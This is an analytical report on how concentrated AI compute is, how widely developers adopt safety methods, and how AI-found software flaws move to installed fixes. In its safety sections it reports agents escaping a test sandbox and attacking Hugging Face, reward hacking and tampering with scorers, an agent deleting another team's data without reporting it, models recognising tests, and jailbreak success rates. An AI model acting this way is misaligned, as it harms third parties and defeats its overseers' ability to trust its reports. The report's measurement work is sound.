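The squared shares of the five developers are 809, 668, 377, 264 and 101, which add up to about 2,220. This is the same concentration as if 4.5 users had equal shares. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

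The estimates for individual developers are rough, but the index is fairly stable. It is about 2,060 if we choose the values within Epoch's ranges that make the five developers as equal as possible, and about 2,800 if we choose those that make them as unequal as possible. Compute among the five is therefore as concentrated as it would be among 3.6 to 4.9 equal users, although it is unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more.

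The result depends on the denominator. Measured against the 16 million H100e in operation, the same five developers contribute only about 325 points to the index. If thousands of small users shared everything else, the index would stay near 325, equivalent to about 31 users of equal size. If the rest were used in blocks as large as SpaceXAI's, it would be about 560, equivalent to 18 users. Both figures indicate an unconcentrated market. The narrow index suits questions about who can build frontier models, and the broad one suits questions about who can get any AI compute.

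A similar calculation for chip ownership gives an index of at least 1,160, two or three times the 325 to 560 for use. Google's quarter of the total contributes 625 points and Meta's tenth contributes 100. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle share about 36 per cent, which adds at least 432 points however they divide it.

Counting models gives yet another answer. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, reports an index of about 490 in 2025 for the organisations that produce frontier models. It also reports that three hyperscalers hold 63 per cent of cloud infrastructure. This figure matches Epoch's for 2024 only by coincidence, because it covers three companies and a different market.

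The Colossus 1 deal shows that tracking only ownership can miss a change in who uses the compute. Moving 300,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 table would raise the index for the five users from 2,220 to about 2,360 but leave the ownership index unchanged.

### Where the trend leads

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's illustration starts them at 20 per cent and has their compute quadruple every year while the world total triples. Their share after t years is then

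20% × (4/3)^t

It doubles in 2.4 years and reaches 80 per cent in 4.8, or in late 2030. Only the ratio of the two growth rates matters, and small changes in it move the date a long way:

| Growth of the top two, per year | Growth of the world total, per year | Share doubles in | Share reaches 80% in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 3.5× | 2.6× | 2.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 3× | 2.6× | 4.8 years | 9.7 years |
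| 3× | 3× | Never | Never |

The second row is closest to the 2026 evidence, and the projection is on course so far. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. Growth in spending is a passable proxy for growth in compute this year, because chips became cheaper for the work they do while the rental price of a chip-hour rose by about 30 per cent. World capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI also finds that the amount of new compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, total compute will approach the same growth rate.

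The two companies' computing capacity can't keep growing this fast for five years. They had about 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity has tripled each year, and if both companies kept that up they would need roughly 650 gigawatts by late 2030. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that data-centre demand will reach 156 gigawatts by then, and an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that one gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, 650 gigawatts would cost more than $30 trillion.

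The projection also oddly assumes that the rest of the world's compute grows 2.75-fold in the first year but by less than a third in the fifth. For that to happen, Google and Meta would have to nearly stop expanding their own laboratories, and neither has shown any sign of doing so.

But a physical limit on growth would not by itself stop the top two's share from rising. If they could only double their compute each year while the world total grew by half, the ratio of the two growth factors would still be four to three, and the dates in the table would be the same. The share would depend on who gets the chips when there are too few. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that high fixed costs favour firms that can reserve scarce capacity years ahead. Better models then bring in customers, whose money pays for the next round of building.

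The 2026 figures show owners struggling to keep up. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720 to $740 billion over the full year. Microsoft had just cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. TrendForce expects capital spending at nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to rise 106 per cent in 2026 and 60 per cent in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). In June Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same pace.

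Sources disagree about whether money is already the limit. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck in its account of a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. Both may be right, because the three executives work for small cloud companies. If leading developers can raise money and small cloud companies can't, more expensive capital will concentrate compute further.

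A threshold for this signpost could be based on the two largest users' combined share of compute. On the illustration's assumptions, that share would reach 30 per cent in spring 2027 and 40 per cent in mid-2028. The threshold has to specify which estimate of total compute it uses, because changing the assumed installation delay from one quarter to two raises the two companies' December 2025 share from 18 to 24 per cent.

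### What pulls the other way

Companies that mainly rent out AI chips, known as neoclouds, are probably the most important owners of compute after the hyperscalers. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active capacity, and Epoch AI counts dozens of others. Neoclouds spread the ownership of compute more than its use. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, supplied 65 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026. An ownership index therefore treats CoreWeave as an independent centre of power even though most of its capacity serves companies at the top of the index.

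**National projects.** Governments outside the United States supported purchases that made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies seem to own most of this hardware, so the category overlaps with the neoclouds. Some countries also have public machines, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists three for Britain, including Isambard-AI. The public machines matter for universities and regulators that want to test models without a company's permission, but they barely change the overall shares of compute. Europe 2031 assumes that by 2031 China will own about 15 per cent of the world's compute, Europe about 5 per cent and all other countries apart from the United States about 11 per cent, leaving the United States with close to 70 per cent.

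**Open-weight models.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on chips its developer doesn't own, so the developer can reach a great many users with little compute of its own. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, although Chinese companies owned a small part of the world's compute. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, but downloads also suggest that use is spreading beyond the largest developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that developers outside the top 20 went from about 20 per cent of open-model downloads on Hugging Face to more than half. Open weights do more to spread the use of existing models than the ability to train new ones, which still takes compute on a scale that few can afford.

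**Training over many sites.** *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes multi-site from decentralised training by who is in charge. In multi-site training, one company links several of its data centres, usually because no single place can supply enough electricity. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way. In decentralised training, volunteers or small firms contribute chips over the internet and no central organisation coordinates them. Both use the same technology, but multi-site training helps the largest companies grow, and only decentralised training would disperse control.

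Both rely on giving each site its own copy of the model and a different part of the training data. The copies train separately and then merge what they have learned. Traditionally they had to merge constantly, over very fast connections. Newer methods merge the copies far less often and cut the traffic by a factor of up to 500, which brings training over ordinary internet connections within reach. The copies of one such model, INTELLECT-1, merged every 38 minutes during training.

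As of mid-2025, startups had used decentralised methods to train models of about 10 billion parameters on chips in different continents. These models scored below similar-sized models trained in the usual way, and no project had fully removed central coordination. The method also requires each site to hold a complete copy of the model. Kryś and colleagues leave open whether comparable savings are possible for models too big for one site, which have to be split between sites.

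Scale is another obstacle to decentralised training. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and was the first computing pool to pass 10^18 operations per second. At the same numerical precision, that speed is equivalent to very roughly 15,000 H100s, or under 1 per cent of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Kryś and colleagues expect hyperscalers to keep the lead, partly because they can adopt any improvement that decentralised projects discover. For the next few years, decentralised training is best treated as a way to adapt existing open-weight models, which works well over slow connections, rather than as a rival source of frontier models.

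### When an owner can refuse

A few companies can own most of the compute while many people use it, because most owners make money by renting out their chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI served about a billion people on hardware owned by other companies. SpaceXAI and Google both rent compute to Anthropic, a competitor. This arrangement can continue as long as owners gain more from a rival's rent than they lose to its products.

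An owner's refusal matters most when the user can't go elsewhere in time. At the end of 2025, Amazon Trainium chips at two sites probably supplied 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Anthropic's compute, roughly 40 to 60 per cent of its total. Chip companies sold that much every two or three weeks in 2025, but other customers have already reserved most of the supply. Amazon's cloud business says it is sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). Anthropic would also have to rework software tuned for Trainium to run on other chips. Rival developers are only about two months apart, so a company that lost half its compute for six months would probably lose its place at the frontier.

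Developers seem to recognise the danger of depending on one supplier. OpenAI, which once relied mainly on Microsoft, has added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic has added CoreWeave and SpaceXAI to Amazon and Google. A useful signpost is the share of each leading developer's compute that comes from its largest supplier. An observer might judge the path to be closing if that share exceeds half for three of the five leading developers and new capacity takes more than six months to obtain.

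Having several suppliers helps little if they all stop supplying compute at once. A single government could cause that, since about 72 per cent of the world's compute is in one country. An agreement among the few owners could also cause it, as could a failure at TSMC, which would hit all of them. An index that treats each company as independent will understate this risk.

The same power can also protect people, because a cloud company can cut off a customer who is misusing an open-weight model on its servers. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network with no central operator would have no obvious place to intervene if a criminal, or the model itself, caused trouble. Defenders are better off with a modest number of owners who will serve almost anyone but can stop an attacker than with a single owner or none that can be found.

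## Measuring how widely safety methods are adopted

The usual measure of how widely a safety method has spread is its adoption rate, the share of relevant developers, or of AI use, that it covers. The number of capable developers does not show this, because a company can own a capable model and rent enough chips to serve millions of people without ever checking what the model could help a criminal do.

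A distributed path requires every capable developer to adopt five safety methods, because there is no single leader to make up for a careless developer. Some of these methods lose much of their effect once a developer publishes its model's weights.

| Method | Why every developer has to use it | What is left once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | Defenders need warning, whoever reaches a skill first | The full benefit, if the tests come before publication |
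| Safeguards against misuse (refusals, filters, monitoring, account bans) | Criminals go to whichever model will help them | Mainly refusals, which the user can remove |
| Protection of model weights | A stolen closed model is as hard to control as an open one | Nothing to protect, though security matters until release |
| Incident reporting | Other developers can fix the same fault | Reports from the developer's own service |
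| Alignment training that holds up in use | Badly behaved agents harm people who never chose them | The training, until someone retrains the model |

Evidence that a developer uses a safety method can come from its promises, from what outsiders can verify about its practices, or from how its models behave. A company might promise tests and skip them, or have well-behaved models but no written policy, so an observer should keep a separate adoption rate for each kind of evidence.

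### What developers have promised

The main written promises are safety frameworks, in which a company sets out how it will identify catastrophic risks from its models and keep those risks at an acceptable level. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

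Developers can now show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. But a count of signatories, like any count of pledges, doesn't measure whether developers do what they promised. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that companies' safety practices fell short of the code's standards.

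Reading the frameworks is more informative. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it never mentions, 25 for partial treatment, 50 for moderate treatment and 100 for exemplary treatment. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

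Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The standard is demanding, but a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51, so the median company could nearly triple its score without devising anything new. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

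The method scores what companies write, so, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company could set its danger thresholds too high to catch anything and still score well for having them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24 per cent, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so others can check it. The result still shows that careful drafting can earn a high rank for a company that few people would count among the leading developers.

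Rankings also depend on what the rater counts besides safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20 and Meta 5, because it also counts things like published safety research.

### What outsiders can check

Evidence of practice includes published test results, audits and incident reports. The broadest collection is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies on 37 indicators with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven reviewers graded each company from A to F in six domains, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4), and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety.

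eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. The index also mixes different things. A reviewer may weigh a company's military contracts against its testing programme in any proportion, and the individual grades are confidential, so nobody outside can see how far the reviewers disagreed. Frameworks are one of the six domains, which means that the index partly counts promises again.

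Single incidents can be more revealing than grades. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. One case proves little about a company's habits, but an observer could record whether the developer or someone else disclosed each known incident, and how many days that took. Developers would find this record hard to fake because their victims can also disclose incidents.

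Most other evidence of practice depends on outside testers, who often need the developer's permission to see a model before release. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation of its models will produce meaningful oversight. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has written a standard for independence, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in it. The standard's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a developer's competitor, but the standard does not expressly bar control by one. It also cannot remove the pressure on an evaluator who hopes to be invited back.

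Bak-Coleman's objections are a reason to keep two adoption rates for practices that outsiders check, though they do not show that any particular evaluation was wrong. One rate would count every outside check, and the other would count only checks by government institutes or by testers with no financial tie to the developer. If the first rate were much higher than the second, it would depend mostly on the companies' choice of examiner.

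### How the models behave

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures "reward hacking", or cheating to complete a task. An agent might tamper with the program that scores it, reach a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or cross a boundary it should respect. In Faisal's example, somebody asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

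Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times, and took the mean of the 25 cheating rates. The results ran from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Four developers show how the three kinds of evidence compare:

| Developer | Promises: framework score, 2025 | Practice: index score, July 2026 | Behaviour: cheating rate, December 2026 |
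|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The order is almost the same in every column, which is some evidence that written policies go along with better behaviour. The evidence is thin, because it covers only four companies and Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. Recording one figure per company would therefore miss a weak model from a strong company.

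The four open-weight models in the test cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs. They cheated more often than the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but less often than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are closed, so openness alone does not explain the cheating.

The confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.1 per cent, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8, so noise may explain part of its gap with GPT-6.2 Astra, but not its gap with the open-weight models. Gray Swan pays for the public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is awkward because OpenAI leads the ranking. The order also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

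Other measurements of cheating differ by a factor of more than a hundred. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 transcripts of 22 models attempting 23 hacking challenges and found that cheating accounted for 37.1 per cent of passes under ordinary instructions. Earlier audits, which covered different models and counted different things, had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs and 3.4 per cent of successful runs. The UK AI Security Institute uses a language model to flag rule-breaking in transcripts and treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. A threshold for cheating therefore has to specify the test, its version and the method of checking transcripts.

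### Which share to count

Suppose ten developers make capable models, and six of them screen users' requests for signs of misuse. Those six handle 90 per cent of all AI use. The adoption rate is then 60 per cent if measured by developers and 90 per cent if measured by use. If the six include the three leading developers, the rate among the other seven is three in seven, or 43 per cent. All three figures are correct, so someone arguing for a particular conclusion can choose the one that best supports it.

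The measure of adoption should depend on the harm. A badly behaved agent does damage roughly in proportion to how many people use it, so share of use is the right measure for alignment training. Criminals, however, choose their model. If six of ten developers screen for misuse, criminals can move to the other four, so screening that covers 90 per cent of use may stop hardly any of them. The right measure for screening is therefore how capable the best unscreened model is.

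Open weights lower the figure further. Suppose two of the six developers publish their weights and account for 20 of the 90 percentage points, and that 12 of those 20 come from copies running on other people's computers. The developers can't screen requests to those copies, so the assured share of use falls to 78 per cent. The correction is larger for misuse, because a criminal can download either model. Both therefore count as uncovered, whatever safeguards their developers offer on their own services.

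An adoption rate also depends on the source of the usage data. Chinese open-weight models dominate on OpenRouter, so a rate weighted by its traffic would be far lower than one weighted by all use.

### Safeguards on open-weight models

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards as well as its capabilities. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. It resisted all 31 publicly known attacks meant to hijack an agent. Z.ai had therefore adopted some safeguards, including some that were better than those of its Chinese rivals.

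SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2 gave a worse result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model was a few months behind the leading American models on hacking and biology tasks, but refused none of the offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI's result is compatible with CAISI's if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to openly malicious wording, which is how CAISI interprets its own results.

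GLM-5.3 did no better than GLM-5.2 in a test by Anthropic, a competitor. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic gains if customers distrust open models, so the exact range deserves caution, but CAISI has no product to sell and its findings on GLM-5.2 are consistent with Anthropic's. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 broke instructions when acting as an agent, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

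Closed models have weaknesses too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, records them in every system the institute tested. It also records fast progress in safeguards. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they had needed for a model released six months earlier.

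The lasting difference is what a developer can do after an attack. On Gray Swan's tracker, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons broke GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 2.9 per cent of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2 per cent. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be

1 − (1 − 0.029)^50 = 77%

for GPT-6.2 Astra and 96 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. A company that runs its own service can ban the account long before the fiftieth attempt and repair the weakness for everyone. Nobody can do either for a copy on a private computer, and every test of an open-weight model's refusals is a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse it.

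### The case for releasing them anyway

Advocates of open release answer that defenders need strong tools as much as attackers do. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield" and offered to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws. In the same post, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the model after release (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

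The best example of open weights helping defenders is the attack on Hugging Face. When the company investigated the breach, safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests for help, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Among the other uses of open weights, AISI lists private hosting, a stable model that no provider can alter or withdraw, and safety research that requires access to the parameters.

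The Hugging Face case does expose a fault in counting refusals, because a model that refuses everyone scores perfectly but gives defenders no help. A better measure would pair the share of malicious requests a model refuses with the share of verified defenders' requests it fulfils. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already make organisations register before using the models most capable of finding and exploiting flaws. If registration is quick, hospitals and software maintainers get most of what an open model would give them. But if a small hospital has to wait months for approval, Papadatos's objection would count against closed models too.

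### The safety lag

The safety lag is the time from a method's first use at a leading developer to its use by most followers. Published safety frameworks are the method whose adoption is easiest to date. The first company piloted one in September 2023. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind count as the leaders, the other six companies that the Future of Life Institute rates are the followers. By 3 June 2026, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not, so the safety lag was already more than 33 months. The capability lag for open-weight models was four to seven months on AISI's hacking tests.

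The result depends on which followers are counted. Among the companies that promised frameworks around the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, Stelling and colleagues count twelve that delivered and six that did not. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published. Adding these two and leaving out the same three leaders gives 17 followers, of which nine, just over half, had published by the end of 2025, with a lag of at most 27 months. But this longer list includes companies such as Naver and Cohere, which matter less to the spread of dangerous capabilities than DeepSeek does. Neither comparison covers Moonshot, the developer of the strongest open-weight model. The list should consist of developers whose best model is within a year of the frontier, and it should be fixed before counting.

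Both readings fall short of the example threshold for an opening path, which was adoption by half of followers within 18 months. The contrast with capability is partly unfair, since a developer may run good tests without writing a framework. But writing a framework costs far less than training a model, so followers probably lack the motive more than the means, because customers pay for capability and few ask to see a framework.

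For a dangerous skill, the two lags together give the time for which most followers have the skill without the safeguard:

exposure = (m + S) − (c + L)

Here c is the date when the leader first has the capability, L is the capability lag, m is the date when the leader first uses the safety method and S is the safety lag. As an invented example, suppose a leader's model learns to break into company networks in January and the leader starts screening requests the same month. Followers match the skill after six months, and most of them are screening requests after 24. The exposure is 18 months. If the leader had started screening six months before the skill appeared, and followers had still taken 24 months to adopt screening, the exposure would have been 12 months.

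The formula understates the exposure when followers publish their models' weights. Even if the safety lag is zero, society still has to rely on defences outside those models to protect against their misuse.

Frameworks are the easiest case, but evaluators could also date models' behaviour the way they date capability. CAISI could run its 30 malicious requests and ten attack-building tasks on older American models and find the earliest one that did at least as well as GLM-5.2. The time between the two models' releases would be a safeguard lag directly comparable with the capability lag.

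### Rules that cover only closed models

Law could shorten the safety lag, but several current rules don't cover the developers that lag most. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risk, but The Next Web reports that it so far does not cover open-weight models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the government also decided not to release the framework publicly, so outsiders cannot check which practices it includes. In August, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. A burdensome rule that binds only closed models gives a company deciding between closed and open release one more reason to publish its weights.

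California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. It is still unclear what counts as a violation, and a company that promises less has fewer ways to break its promises. The law therefore gives companies more reason to keep the promises they have made, but may discourage them from making precise ones.

China's AI rules aim more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse of AI for hacking or biology, according to Stanford's Graham Webster, cited by The Next Web. But Chinese companies have binding duties to report incidents, which the Future of Life Institute credited in 2025 with giving them stronger basic accountability than Western firms on some indicators. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks, so they score zero in a count of frameworks, though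 they may report incidents more regularly than companies with long policies.

### How adoption figures mislead

A count of safety frameworks can miss weakened commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta still have frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that all four have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. Five of the nine rated companies have frameworks, but the number with a firm pledge to pause regardless of what rivals do would be close to zero.

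Conditions tied to competitors are especially bad for a distributed path. If each company may relax its standard when a rival does, the least careful developer can lead all the others to lower theirs, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will do so first. Stelling and colleagues warn of this effect. They also found that without a log of changes, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment. An observer should save every version with its date and mark each commitment as firm, conditional or discretionary.

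Ratings can also change the documents they measure, because a company can earn a better mark by adding the provisions raters look for without changing its practices. xAI's conduct, for example, has differed from what it wrote. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose hacking results exceeded those thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI also released the model without a model card, the document in which developers report test results, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. Raters can limit this by giving credit only when there is evidence that a company has carried out a provision, such as a published test result or a named auditor.

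Behavioural tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises them. Suppose an agent cheats on a fifth of ordinary tasks but never on tests it recognises, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Its measured cheating rate is 2 per cent, but its real rate is 20 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute found that models up to October 2025 could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so unprompted. Kouremetis found that stern warnings against cheating cut the average cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more after a warning. If the wording of a prompt can change behaviour this much, other signs that somebody is watching could also change it.

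Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but a model can still detect that a task looks artificial. The best check is to compare test results with records of real use. If a developer's cheating rate in tests falls from 8 per cent to 1 per cent while incidents per million real tasks stay the same, an observer should not count its alignment training as adopted.

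## Measuring defensive deployment in cybersecurity

Protection against criminals who run open-weight models privately has to come from the software they attack. AI has made one part of that protection, finding flaws, much easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026. But a newly discovered flaw stays dangerous until somebody writes a fix, releases it and installs it on the machines that need it. The number of discoveries can therefore rise quickly without any hospital becoming safer. A measure of defensive deployment should count the fixes running on the machines at risk.

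### From a discovered flaw to an installed fix

The best public record of this chain comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, so they could fix it before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, for vulnerabilities. Outsiders can follow only the open-source work. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products without adding to Anthropic's public figures.

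The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes has a count for every step except the last:

| Step | Measure | Reading on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Check | Candidates that outside security firms have reviewed | 6,376 (17%), of which 6,009 were real |
| Report | Reports sent to maintainers | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Acknowledge | Reports that maintainers have answered | 3,635 (71% of reports) |
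| Fix | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix | 629 (12% of reports) |
| Install | Median days until users install the fix | No figure |

Anthropic says checking limits the pace of the work. Six security firms reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. They found that 94 per cent of the reviewed candidates were real, but that figure includes flaws already reported and some that maintainers do not intend to fix.

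Some maintainers have asked for unreviewed findings, which means they do the checking themselves. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went out this way. The results can be poor. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he had received through Glasswing. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Maintainers have also given lower severity ratings than Claude. In one set of flaws, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). A good measure for the checking step is therefore the share of reports that maintainers confirm, at the severity they assign.

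The share of flaws fixed depends on which of Anthropic's records one uses. Besides the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a ledger that lists each finding. In November Anthropic had marked 217 flaws there as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, a fix rate of about 4 per cent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses these figures to argue that Glasswing has failed to deliver, because Anthropic had added only 15 fixes to the ledger since September. But the dashboard's count of released fixes, which includes fixes by maintainers who never answered the report, rose by 208 over the same period, to 629.

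The dashboard is probably the better guide to released fixes. VulnCheck itself traced 442 publicly recorded flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marked as fixed. Both companies have an interest in the answer, since VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the models that find them.

Even the better count is hard to read as a trend. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 fixes for 1,596 reports in May, or 6 per cent. The share rose to about 18 per cent by early September and fell back to 12 per cent in November. Anthropic had more than doubled the number of reports in two months, and maintainers had had little time to deal with the new ones, so the fall does not mean that they slowed down. A steadier measure would be the share of flaws reported in a given month that had a released fix 90 days later.

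The average time to fix a flaw has the opposite fault. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports an average of two weeks for serious flaws. Maintainers had fixed only 75 of 530 by then, so the average is biased low, as it is for replication times.

Organisations fix flaws faster when they repair their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, which scans code and proposes repairs, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Volunteer maintainers have less time, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A project that can fix 100 flaws a month can keep up with 80 reports a month. If AI doubles the reports to 160, the backlog grows by 60 a month, and after six months a new report waits more than three months. The extra reports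 then delay each fix, unless the maintainers can identify the dangerous flaws and fix them first.

Installing a fix is usually the slowest step, and the people who find flaws can't see it happen. Anthropic warns that a released fix may not be widely installed. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports measurements of the delay. Moody's, the credit-rating company, used data from Bitsight, a firm that rates organisations' security. The median was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for the rest. The example threshold for an opening path was a median under 14 days for critical flaws, so 87 days is about six times too slow. The data date from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Organisations may have sped up since.

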